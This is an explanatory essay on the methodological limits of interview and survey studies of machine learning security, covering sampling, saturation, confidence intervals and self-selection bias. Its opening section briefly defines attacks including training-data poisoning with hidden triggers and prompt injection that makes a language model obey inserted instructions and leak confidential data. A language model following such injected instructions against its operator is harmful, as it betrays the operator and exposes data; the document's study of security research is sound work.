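# Methodological limits of practitioner studies on machine learning security

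## What are practitioner studies of machine learning security, and what is claimed from them?

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a model, learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. ML security is the protection of these systems against deliberate attacks, including attacks on the model, its training data and its inputs. Researchers call the attacks specific to ML, and the defences against them, adversarial machine learning (AML). In a practitioner study, researchers interview or survey people who build, run or secure ML systems professionally to learn what they do in practice. Much of what people say about how well industry protects its models comes from a handful of these studies, which had between 12 and 271 participants.

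Five attacks illustrate what ML security deals with. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model performs badly, or misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs might label every picture containing a smiley as a cat. In evasion, the attacker slightly alters an input so that the unchanged model gets it wrong, for example by labelling a dog as a cat. In model stealing, the attacker queries the model many times and uses the answers to build a copy. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's outputs to infer whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. In prompt injection, the attacker inserts instructions into the text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes and may, for example, reveal confidential data. The cat-and-dog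 examples come from a handout that Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) showed their interviewees in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Outsiders can seldom see whether a firm guards against any of this, because firms rarely publish their defences or their incidents. A few attacks on working systems are public. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, list the poisoning of VirusTotal's malware detector, the evasion of face recognition at the payments company Ant Group, and the manipulation of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by Twitter users. They add that such reports may understate the true number, since AML attacks are hard to detect and calls for auditing ML systems are fairly recent. Firms are also wary of researchers, and two multinationals turned Bieringer and colleagues away after internal risk assessments. Researchers therefore ask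 individual engineers, who may, if promised anonymity, describe things their employer would never publish.

### The main studies

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) reported the earliest practitioner study of machine learning security in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They interviewed a developer of ML models and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, though at some, one person filled both roles. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, used a 25-question online survey to measure how aware individual practitioners were of attacks and defences. Bieringer and colleagues had 15 people at small European companies draw the ML system they worked on and mark where an attacker might get in. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, used a longer questionnaire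 to ask about attacks that respondents had witnessed and attacks that worried them.

Mink and colleagues then returned to interviews to find out why practitioners do not put defences in place. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked mainly who can access a firm's models and data, to compare the answers with the assumptions behind academic attacks. The latest of the seven, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), pairs a short survey of professionals with a separate study of students.

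| Study | Data collection | Method | Participants | Recruitment channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | Not stated | Interviews, two roles at each organisation | 28 organisations | Not stated |
| Boenisch and colleagues, 2021 | July to October 2020 | Online questionnaire | 83 people, after removal of students | Institutional websites and social media; ML groups on Reddit and LinkedIn |
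| Bieringer and colleagues, preprint 2021, published 2022 | Stated as April to July 2019; probably 2020 | Interviews with a drawing task | 15 people | Authors' networks, start-up databases, LinkedIn, email |
| Grosse and colleagues, preprint 2022, published 2023 | No calendar dates; two to three years after Siva Kumar and colleagues | Online questionnaire | 139 people | Authors' networks, social media, direct messages in Slack communities |
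| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | Not stated | Interviews | 21 people | Upwork, a platform for freelancers; one acquaintance |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2024 | 21 April to 6 July 2023 | Online questionnaire | 271 people, 201 of whom answered every question | Twitter, LinkedIn, personal contacts, Slack communities |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | Not stated; one recruiting event was in March 2023 | Online questionnaire | 12 people | Posters at the Women in Cybersecurity conference; a university's alumni message board |

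The gaps in the table matter to anyone using the results. Siva Kumar and colleagues do not say how they found their 28 organisations, so a reader cannot tell whether these were Microsoft's customers, its business contacts or strangers. Bieringer and colleagues date their interviews to 2019 but also write that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to hold every one remotely, which cannot be right for that year. Their first version appeared in 2021, so the interviews most likely took place in 2020. The survey of 139 people by Grosse and colleagues can be dated only indirectly. One respondent mentioned the vulnerabilities in the software library Log4j, which became widely known in December 2021, so at least some of the answers probably came in after that.

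The data can also be older than the publication dates suggest. The 2026 paper draws partly on people who saw a poster in March 2023, and none of the seven papers reports collecting data after that summer. They contain little evidence on prompt injection, which is now a common concern. Grosse and colleagues built their 2023 questionnaire around six older attacks and did not send it to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Kakkad and colleagues describe prompt injection in their background section but did not include it in the list of attacks on neural networks that they asked respondents to judge.

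### Five kinds of claim

Readers take quite different things from these studies, and the evidence that settles one kind of claim can be useless for another.

An existence claim holds that something occurs at least once, so a single true account is enough to establish it, however the researchers recruited the respondent. One respondent told Grosse and colleagues that a partner firm's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. If that account is accurate, then poisoning by insiders happens. However, an account may not establish that an attack occurred. Two other respondents in the same survey reported that self-driving vehicles had misread images, which looks like evasion, but they doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. If nobody in a small sample has seen an attack, attacks may still be happening elsewhere.

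Some claims explain how or why something comes about. Mink and colleagues found that their interviewees learned what their projects, compliance courses and degrees required. Those requirements rarely included adversarial machine learning, so many interviewees never encountered it. This explanation is plausible and comes from people with direct experience, but the interviews do not show how many firms it applies to. The researchers say they set out to discover which roadblocks exist and did not try to measure how common they are.

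Some of the claims are that two properties are associated. Boenisch and colleagues gave each respondent an awareness score, based on the attacks and defences the person knew, and found a correlation of 0.36 between that score and the time the person had worked with ML, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An association does not show which property causes the other. In the survey of 139 people, the 40 who reported knowledge of AML were more concerned about its attacks than the other 99. Grosse and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because knowledge may raise concern, or concerned people may read up on the subject. Also, if people who are both knowledgeable and worried are especially likely to fill in a form about AI security, the sample will contain a link between knowledge and concern that is weaker or absent among practitioners at large.

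A prevalence claim gives the share of a population that has some property. The best-known figure in this literature is a prevalence claim from Siva Kumar and colleagues, who found that 22 of the 25 organisations that gave them a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. The figure needs no further defence as a description of those 25, but applying it to industry as a whole requires a reason to think that they resemble other organisations.

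To show that practitioners' attitudes have changed over time, researchers would have to put the same question to comparable samples at two known dates. A security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that adversarial machine learning (AML) looked "futuristic", and they reported that organisations still emphasised traditional security. Grosse and colleagues could not confirm that practitioners see AML as futuristic, and pointed out that two to three years separated the surveys. Attitudes may have shifted in that time, but the later survey also reached different people through different channels and asked them different questions. Any of these differences could produce the contrast even if attitudes had not changed.

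### The vocabulary of sampling

Whether a figure from a study applies to industry more broadly depends on who the participants were and how they came to take part. Survey researchers have terms for these factors.

The target population is everyone or everything a claim is about, for example all firms that run ML in production. The sampling frame is the list or channel from which researchers draw participants. The two rarely coincide. Mink and colleagues wanted to learn about people who build predictive models in companies, but their frame was the freelancers on Upwork, which leaves out every practitioner without a profile there. A frame can also be hard to determine. When Boenisch and colleagues posted a link in Reddit and LinkedIn groups, nobody could tell how many practitioners saw it.

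In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so the researcher can weight each participant's answer by 1/*p*, where *p* is that participant's chance of selection. For example, if a researcher draws one in every 100 small firms and one in every 10 large ones, each small firm in the sample counts as 100 firms and each large one as 10. If the selected firms answer, the weighted share giving a particular answer estimates the share in the whole frame, and the researcher can calculate how far the estimate might be off by chance. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach and willing to take part. Their chances of selection are unknown, so the researcher cannot calculate these weights, however large the sample is.

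None of the seven studies reports a probability sample, though this matters little for some purposes. Mink and colleagues sought a varied group of interviewees rather than a representative one, which suits a search for explanations. Boenisch and colleagues write that they do not claim general validity for their results. Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that their sample matches the larger population of AI practitioners, after comparing their respondents' gender, age, education and company size with earlier surveys. This match is better evidence that the sample is typical in gender and age than that it is typical in security, since two engineers of the same age and education can work for firms with very different defences.

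Finally, the studies differ in their unit of analysis, which can be people, teams, systems or firms. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted organisations, while Bieringer and colleagues counted people. Bieringer's 15 interviewees worked at 11 companies, and three of the interviewees worked at the same healthcare firm. In an anonymous online survey, several respondents may share an employer without the researchers knowing, so a percentage of respondents can't be treated as a percentage of firms.

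### "Most organisations do not secure their ML"

Many readers take this sentence, or something close to it, from the literature. Mink and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier work found most organisations to be insufficiently protected, and in their introduction they cite Siva Kumar and colleagues for the point. Kakkad and colleagues report the same 28 organisations as showing that the majority of ML engineers and incident responders lack the skills to secure ML systems, although the original claim was about organisations lacking tools. (They also describe the online questionnaire of Boenisch and colleagues, which had 83 respondents, as interviews with 72.) But the wording was already broad in the 2020 paper, where Siva Kumar and colleagues refer to "industry practitioners" in general in the abstract and acknowledge only in the paragraph on limitations that their sample may not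 represent all industries that use ML.

The target population is unclear, because "organisations" could mean every firm that has ever trained a model or only those whose products depend on one. Siva Kumar and colleagues studied only organisations with relatively mature investments in ML, included no start-ups, and drew most of their cases from the United States and Europe and from security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Such organisations may protect their models better than average, in which case the true share of unprotected firms would be higher, but this is only a guess. Siva Kumar and colleagues state neither a sampling frame nor a selection method, so a reader cannot tell in which direction the sample is biased, or by how much.

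The unit being counted matters just as much. Suppose that 90 of 100 firms are small, each with one undefended model and three practitioners, and the other ten are large, each with 50 defended models and 100 practitioners. Then 90 per cent of the firms do not secure their ML, but 85 per cent of the models are defended and 79 per cent of the practitioners work at a firm that defends its models. A survey of firms and a survey of practitioners could both be flawless and still seem to contradict each other.

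A firm that lacks "the right tools" may still protect itself in other ways, such as by controlling who can query its model, which requires no special AML software. The number of organisations without the right tools is also uncertain. Siva Kumar and colleagues give it as 25 of 28 in their introduction and as 22 of 25 in their findings, where they explain that three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. Counting those three as organisations without tools gives the larger figure, though the paper does not say that this is how it arose. The share without the right tools could range from 22 of 28 (79 per cent), if all three had them, to 25 of 28 (89 per cent), if none did.

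The claim is much narrower when fully specified. In or before 2020, 22 of 25 organisations told interviewers from Microsoft that they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. The 25 organisations had relatively mature investments in ML, most were American or European, and most were in security-sensitive fields.

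## What can fifteen to thirty interviews show?

Interviews with 15 to 30 people can show that a problem exists and often how it arises, but they don't reliably show how common it is. The interview studies of ML security fall in this range, yet readers mostly remember the proportions they report, such as the 22 of 25 organisations without the right security tools.

### Reasons that a questionnaire would miss

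Whoever writes a questionnaire has to guess in advance which answers people might give. An interviewer can ask people to explain their answers, and sometimes the explanation is the main finding. Mink and colleagues asked an engineer at a data science contractor whether any attack on ML worried them. The engineer named adversarial examples, the altered inputs that attackers use for evasion, but mistakenly believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's back end. The company let outsiders send inputs to its models, which is all the access an attacker needs to construct adversarial examples. On a questionnaire, the engineer would probably have ticked that they knew of evasion and thought it unlikely, and the researchers would have taken this for an informed judgement.

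A manager who built models for a bank said "I think we are covered", because any attacker would face the security team first. But clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, and a dishonest client might extract some of that data without facing the security team. Other interviewees said they knew about adversarial machine learning, but further questioning showed that they were thinking of generative adversarial networks, a method of training models to produce realistic images and other data. A survey that asked people to rate their own knowledge would have counted them as informed.

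Interviews can also show how a gap in protection follows from the way people divide their work. A poisoning attack often takes place while a firm is collecting its data, but the damage appears only once the model is in use. Some data scientists did not know how their data had been gathered, and a data engineer did not know what the models would need. One data scientist trained on whatever the client sent. When the work is split this way, nobody can follow an attack from start to finish. When asked who should deal with attacks, different interviewees named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the owner of the company.

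Siva Kumar and colleagues found a different reason for inaction. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular ML libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against AML attacks already, perhaps because they assumed companies like Google and Facebook had tested them. One organisation that rented its ML from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle robustness.

Such findings can help anyone who later writes a questionnaire. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, the published version of their drawing study, report that interviewees often mixed up ML security with ordinary security. A participant might, for example, bring up cryptographic keys while discussing evasion. Interviewees also tended to describe whole workflows, sometimes with several uses of ML, whereas most academic research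 studies one model in isolation. When asked in a survey whether "the model" has defences, such people may have no single model in mind and may count a password as a defence.

### When to stop interviewing

Most interviewers stop at saturation, when further interviews yield no new themes. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term "theoretical saturation" in 1967 with a stricter meaning. They were building theories from interview data, and they stopped when new data no longer helped them develop the theory's categories. Many later researchers kept the word but check only whether new themes are still emerging. Mink and colleagues say that they stopped at "theoretical saturation" but define it as the point when no new themes emerged, which is the looser test.

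The usual evidence that a small number of interviews is enough comes from 60 interviews with female sex workers in West Africa. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020), Guest and two other colleagues found 114 themes in these interviews in 2006. Seventy per cent had appeared by the sixth interview and 92 per cent by the twelfth. Many researchers have since cited twelve as a sufficient number. In *To saturate or not to saturate?* (2021), Braun and Clarke object that this ignores the 2006 paper's own cautions that the women were a fairly homogeneous group, the aims were narrow, and the interviewers asked everyone similar questions. Mink and colleagues interviewed a much more varied group, who lived on five continents and worked on, among other things, house prices, speech recognition, oil reserves and military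 intelligence.

Later work suggests that 15 to 30 interviews catch most themes but not all. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) re-analyses five studies of 30 to 70 interviews each, counting codes, the labels that researchers attach to passages of a transcript. Ninety per cent of the codes had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews, but the last new code came in the final interview or close to it. These percentages are relative to what each study eventually found. Guest and colleagues point out that saturation measured against the total found in a finished set of interviews will always reach 100 per cent.

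They propose a test that avoids this problem. The researcher counts the themes in the first four to six interviews, then the new themes in the latest two or three, and divides the second number by the first. If the result is at most 5 per cent, or zero on the stricter version, the researcher may stop. Bieringer and colleagues give enough detail for readers to apply a similar test. No new topics emerged after their eighth interview and they stopped after the fifteenth, so their last seven interviews easily meet the zero threshold. Mink and colleagues do not report how many interviews passed without a new theme, so readers cannot check their claim of saturation. The methodologist Janice Morse complained more than 20 years ago that saturation in qualitative research was "evident mainly by declaration".

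A run of seven interviews with nothing new is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose one practitioner in ten holds a view that nobody has yet mentioned. The chance that seven randomly chosen practitioners all lack it is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. The researchers could therefore easily conclude that they had heard every view when they had missed one held by a tenth of practitioners.

Braun and Clarke object more fundamentally that counting themes until no new ones appear treats them as objects already in the data. In the kind of analysis they practise, the researcher produces themes by interpreting what people said, and further interpretation can always produce more. In their view, no number of interviews is sufficient in itself, and "saturation" often serves only to make a sample size look justified.

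How much this matters depends on the theme. An interviewee can simply state a concrete fact, such as that their company has made nobody responsible for defending its models, and it makes sense to ask whether further interviews bring up more facts like it. Describing how an engineer imagines an attacker takes much more interpretation. Braun and Clarke describe a study by Hennink and colleagues that found a similar difference. Nine interviews were enough to identify the range of common issues, but fully understanding the rarer and more abstract ones took 16 to 24, and for some of these even the full set of 25 was too few.

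In 2016, Malterud and colleagues suggested that researchers instead consider "information power", which is how much they can learn from the sample about their particular question. *Determinants of readiness to implement forensic patient-oriented research* explains that, on this view, a smaller sample is enough when the aims are narrow, the participants have experience highly specific to the topic, existing theory guides the study, the data are rich, and the analysis concentrates on a single case. These conditions can conflict. *Identifying relevant factors for successful implementation into routine practice*, an interview study about heart failure care, had broad aims that called for more participants, but the participants' expertise allowed for fewer.

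By these criteria, 21 interviews are not many for a study as broad as Mink and colleagues', which asked what stops practitioners from learning about AML, assessing its risks and implementing defences. They developed their themes from the interviews and compared people across many companies. Nearly half of the interviewees did not know about AML, so they had little direct experience of choosing or rejecting a defence. The quality of the conversations counts in the study's favour, because the interviews lasted 80 minutes on average and used a detailed guide and follow-up questions. Information power doesn't set a required number of interviews, but it gives a reason to trust the study's findings about how practitioners learn more than its findings about how they weigh up defences.

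### The chance of missing something

The calculation about the run of seven works for any sample size. Let *p* be the share of a large population that has some practice, and suppose a researcher picks *n* people from it at random. Each person lacks the practice with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The researcher finds at least one person who has the practice with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for the sample sizes of the three interview studies.

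| Share of the population with the practice | 15 interviews | 21 interviews | 28 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

A researcher who interviewed 21 randomly chosen practitioners would very probably find a practice that one in five follows. The chance of missing a practice would be about one in three if 5 per cent follow it, and about four in five if 1 per cent do. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the researcher would need 59 interviews in the first case and 299 in the second.

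Researchers often want to hear something at least twice before they call it a theme, which takes more interviews. Guest and colleagues describe a tool by Fugard and Potts for calculating how many interviews are needed. For an 80 per cent chance of finding at least two instances of a theme that 10 per cent of the population share, a researcher needs to interview 29 people. With 21 people, the chance is 64 per cent.

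All these figures are too high for real interviews, even if participants are selected at random. The formula assumes that everyone who follows a practice mentions it, but people leave things out in open conversation. If 10 per cent of practitioners follow a practice and only half of them mention it, the chances of hearing about it are those in the 5 per cent row. People from the same firm also tend to describe the same arrangements. The 15 people in the study by Bieringer and colleagues worked at 11 companies, so for a practice that a whole company either follows or does not, the effective sample size is closer to 11 than to 15. The chance of finding a practice that 10 per cent of companies follow then falls from 0.79 to 0.69.

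### One defence among 21 practitioners

Mink and colleagues report that all but one of their 21 interviewees had implemented no defence against AML attacks. The researchers were not trying to measure prevalence, so they do not claim that "95 per cent of practitioners do not defend their models", though others could easily quote the result that way. For the same reason, they did not calculate how closely their coders agreed, a statistic that matters more when a study counts things. Their results mostly refer to "several" or "a few" participants and give few exact numbers.

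Suppose, though, that the 21 had been a random sample. One of them had implemented a defence, which gives an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 24 per cent for the share of all practitioners who had done so. If the true share were below 0.1 per cent, a random sample of 21 would include even one such practitioner less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were above 24 per cent, the sample would include one or none less than 2.5 per cent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with hardly any practitioners having implemented a defence, or with nearly a quarter having done so. None of the interviewees reported monitoring their models for attacks, and the interval for 0 of 21 extends to 16 per cent.

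Even these wide intervals account only for the sampling error in a random sample of all practitioners, but Mink and colleagues recruited freelancers on Upwork. If freelancers defend their models less often than permanent staff do, the result is biased by an unknown amount that the interval does not reflect. Interviewing 200 more freelancers would narrow the interval but would not reduce this bias.

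The explanations have a different weakness. Mink and colleagues conclude that three "primary" factors hamper the use of defences: a lack of motivation and teaching material, an inability to assess the risk, and company structures and goals that favour other work. To show that isolated teams, for example, lead to undefended models, a researcher would want to compare firms that defend their models with firms that do not. If teams were just as isolated at the firms with defences, isolation could hardly be the main obstacle. Only one interviewee had implemented a defence, so the study allows almost no such comparison. Calling the factors primary also implies a ranking, which is hard to justify without measuring how common each one is or how strong its effect is.

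Some of the evidence is also hypothetical. Many interviewees had no experience with defences, so the researchers asked how they would implement one. Several said they would look for a ready-made package or something from their cloud provider. One thought customers would accept a less accurate model if an attack might otherwise ruin the project, while another was sure a bank would not give up any accuracy, because errors cost it money. These are sensible predictions from people who know their workplaces, but nobody had actually made these decisions. The study provides stronger evidence when interviewees describe what already happens, such as security courses that covered passwords and phishing but never attacks on models.

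The most informative interviewee may be an exception. A data scientist who worked on military intelligence was the only one to recall an assigned task that explicitly took AML into account and to have colleagues who specialised in ML security. This person said that their team saw such attacks "all the time" and had to convince its data suppliers that the threat was real. That suggests the hypothesis that firms put defences in place once they meet attackers regularly, whatever their training courses cover. One interview cannot confirm this, but a larger survey could test it by comparing sectors that face many attacks with those that face few.

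### The counts in the 2020 study

Siva Kumar and colleagues present more numbers than Mink and colleagues do, but the numbers are not always consistent. They give their headline figure both as 25 of 28 and, without three government bodies, as 22 of 25, and it is unclear what question the organisations were answering. According to the text, 22 said they lacked the right tools, but the table cited there gives the question as "Do you secure your ML systems today", with 22 answering no and 3 answering yes. These are different questions, since an organisation might have good tools and never use them. Both may have produced the same split, but it seems more likely that the authors asked one question and described it in two ways.

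Another table shows which attack would affect each organisation the most. Respondents could choose only one attack, yet the votes add up to 29 for 28 organisations. The table of organisation types also adds up to 29, with 23 in security-sensitive fields where the text has 22. The tables of organisation size and ML strategy both add up to 28. The authors do not explain the difference, but they interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, so they may have counted one organisation under two types and recorded two votes for it. They also quote "a large retail organization", although their list of types does not include retail.

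A more substantial discrepancy between the text and the votes concerns privacy. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy, but poisoning, which corrupts a model's behaviour, received 10 votes. The two attacks that mainly threaten privacy received 7 between them: 4 for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model, and 3 for membership inference. Model stealing received 6.

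The study by Siva Kumar and colleagues appeared in May 2020 at a workshop of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering association, according to its bibliographic record. A version from March 2021 still contains all these discrepancies.

Most of the discrepancies in the counts are small, and they do not change the main result. The exact 95 per cent interval is about 59 to 92 per cent for the lowest possible count, 22 of 28, and about 69 to 97 per cent for 22 of 25. If the organisations had been a random sample, a reader could conclude with some confidence that more than half of all such organisations lacked the right tools, whichever count is correct.

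But nothing suggests that the sample was random, and fairly ordinary differences in willingness to be interviewed could matter more than the counting errors. Suppose that organisations without the right tools were five times as likely to agree to an interview with Microsoft, perhaps because they hoped for advice. If 59 per cent of the population lacked the tools, we would then expect 88 per cent of the sample to lack them, and 59 per cent is well below the lower end of the interval for 22 of 25. If organisations with something to hide were more likely to refuse, the true share could instead be higher than 88 per cent.

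The ranking of attacks is much more fragile. Poisoning stays in first place if one vote is removed, but its lead over model stealing, 10 votes to 6, could easily be due to chance. In 16 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven comes up 45 per cent of the time. Further down the list, where attacks received between 2 and 4 votes, a single vote can create or break a tie. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial ML, so most of the voters were probably reacting to a list of 11 attacks that the interviewers had just explained. The quotations do not depend on the counts. An organisation's description of attacks on its models as an "unknown unknown" is evidence that at least one organisation felt unprepared.

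Other writers have repeated the numbers with fewer qualifications. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) gives the figure as 25 of 28 "businesses", although the sample included governments and non-profits, and leaves out the three missing answers. The same figure appears in Microsoft's *AI risk assessment*, a guidance page that was still online in June 2026. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021), a talk by a Microsoft researcher, cites a recent survey in which almost 90 per cent of "corporations and government entities" said that they were not equipped to protect their models. If this is the same survey, as the figure suggests, three of its four government bodies had given no usable answer. *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022*, in the trade publication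 Dark Reading, reports that only three of 28 companies had taken steps to secure their ML. Three is the number that answered yes, but the 28 include organisations that never answered, so the article counts them as having answered no.

### Fourteen responses from finance

In a more recent study, *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) looked at how financial institutions use AI to collect and analyse information about attackers. They interviewed six people at banks and consultancies, used the interviews to design a questionnaire, and received 14 responses. They describe the results as "indicative signals", do not claim that their percentages estimate prevalence, and warn that people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

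The interviews produced the kind of explanation that small samples are good for. A consultant said that clients often adopt AI features because they come bundled with products the clients already buy, and that many of these features stay switched off. A questionnaire with only a question about whether an institution "has" AI tools would have recorded the unused features as adoption. A security officer at a bank said that auditors would reject any conclusion the bank could not explain. A colleague in the same field had noticed that people stop paying attention to alerts they do not understand.

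With 14 responses, each person accounts for 7.1 percentage points. The 35.7 per cent of respondents who had directly encountered attacks on AI, such as evasion or poisoning, are five people. Even for a random sample, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 65 per cent. Only eight of the 14 listed finance as their sector. The authors say they do not use the answers from energy and education to generalise about finance, but their percentages for use and for attacks include all 14 respondents.

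Even figures described as indicative can mislead readers if they are reported wrongly. In the abstract, the share who had encountered attacks is 28.6 per cent, or four people, instead of five. This hardly matters for an exploratory study, since several people reported an attack whichever count is right. A more serious discrepancy is that 57.1 per cent of respondents use AI infrequently according to the abstract, but every day according to the results section. The interviews cannot settle which is right, because they concern AI in threat intelligence, while the survey question covered cybersecurity work in general.

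The survey is not an independent check on the interviews either, because Karaosman and colleagues sent it to the same institutions, where it reached some additional staff. If those institutions are unusual, perhaps because they are more open to researchers than most banks, the interviews and the survey will agree but both be unrepresentative.

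## What goes wrong when survey respondents choose themselves?

An online questionnaire can reach many more people than interviews can. A larger sample reduces random error but not the error from self-selection, which arises when people decide for themselves whether to take part. If practitioners who protect their models are more likely to answer than those who don't, a survey will overstate how common protection is.

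### Response rates and odds

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 practitioners secure their models, and that a researcher invites all 1,000 to a survey. Of the 100 who secure their models, 30 per cent answer, perhaps because the subject interests them. Only 10 per cent of the other 900 answer. The researcher receives 30 answers from people who secure their models and 90 from people who do not. The share who secure their models is therefore 25 per cent among respondents, but 10 per cent among all 1,000 practitioners.

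The general rule is easiest to write in odds, which are the number of people with a property divided by the number without it:

sample odds = population odds × (response rate of people with the property ÷ response rate of people without it)

In the example, the population odds are 1/9 and the ratio of response rates is 3, so the sample odds are 1/3, or 25 per cent. Only the ratio of the response rates matters, so rates of 3 and 1 per cent would give the same result. If the researcher invited 100,000 practitioners instead of 1,000, 12,000 would answer and the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, but the estimate would still be 25 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent.

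A threefold difference in how likely two groups are to respond can build up from smaller differences. To end up in the data, a practitioner has to see the invitation, open the questionnaire and finish it. If people who secure their models are 1.44 times as likely as others to complete each step, they are about three times as likely to complete all three.

Run backwards, the rule gives the population share that would produce a particular survey result:

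| Share of respondents with the property | True share if they are a third as likely to answer as others | Half as likely | Equally likely | Twice as likely | Three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 18% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 25% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 75% |

Self-selection is least likely to reverse a large majority. If 90 per cent of respondents have no defences, the true share could be below half only if people without defences were more than nine times as likely to answer as people with them. A much smaller difference in response rates could reverse a result near 50 per cent.

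Nobody knows how much self-selection biases surveys of ML security, or even in which direction. Engineers who find attacks interesting may be more willing to answer, and their models may also be better defended. But firms that take security seriously may forbid their staff to discuss it with strangers, in which case a survey would miss some of the best practice.

### Meng's decomposition of survey error

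Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, describes the same problem with a formula that works for any average, including a percentage. Give every member of the population a value *G*, which is 1 if they secure their models and 0 if they do not. Give them also a value *R*, which is 1 if the survey records their answer and 0 otherwise. The survey result is the mean of *R* × *G* divided by the mean of *R*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by the mean of *R*. If we then write the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations, we get

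survey average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between having a property and being recorded in the survey. It is positive if people with the property are more likely to answer and negative if they are less likely. The sampling fraction *f* is the number of respondents divided by the size of the population, so the middle term shrinks to zero as the survey approaches a census. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of *G* in the population, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no property, it is largest when the population splits evenly.

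In the example, *f* is 0.12, so the middle term is 2.71. The correlation is 0.185 and σ is 0.3, and multiplying the three terms gives the error of 15 percentage points. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people came to respond, but it assumes their answers are true.

In a simple random sample, the correlation ρ is close to zero, typically about 1/√*N* in size, where *N* is the size of the population. Without random selection it can be larger, and even a tiny correlation can make estimates much less accurate when the population is large. Meng estimated that, before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting this in a large academic survey was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

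That 400 is the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error. The 120 respondents in the example have an effective sample size of 4, so a researcher who surveyed four practitioners picked at random would, on average, come about as close to the true 10 per cent.

ρ is hard to judge by intuition because a correlation as small as 0.005 can cause a large error. Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed 271 practitioners in 2023, could find no reliable estimate of how many people work with AI in industry. If there are a million, and half of them have some property, a correlation of 0.003 would be enough to put a survey of 271 people off by ten percentage points. If there are only 50,000, it would take a correlation of 0.015. For small surveys of large populations, the ratio of response rates is easier to think about, because the ratio needed for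 a ten-point error is about 1.5 in both cases.

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the survey alone, because *R* is 1 for everyone in it. They need the true population average from another source. Meng could use the election result, but there is no comparable count of firms that defend their models.

### The vaccine surveys

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded the COVID-19 vaccine doses given in the United States. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used this count to check three online surveys that asked American adults between January and May 2021 whether they had received a first dose.

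| Survey | Typical number of responses | How people entered the survey | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Random invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Random invitations to households whose email or phone number the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

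Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10. Its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and had almost no chance of containing the true figure. The Axios–Ipsos intervals were much wider and contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's count may have been slightly wrong, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming errors of 5 per cent in either direction. The two large surveys still overestimated uptake by at least 14 and 11 points.

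Both large surveys invited people at random, but random invitations are not enough if people then choose whether to answer. Both surveys also overstated how fast uptake rose, as their errors grew from a few points in January. Repeating a biased ML security survey every year may therefore not show the trend correctly.

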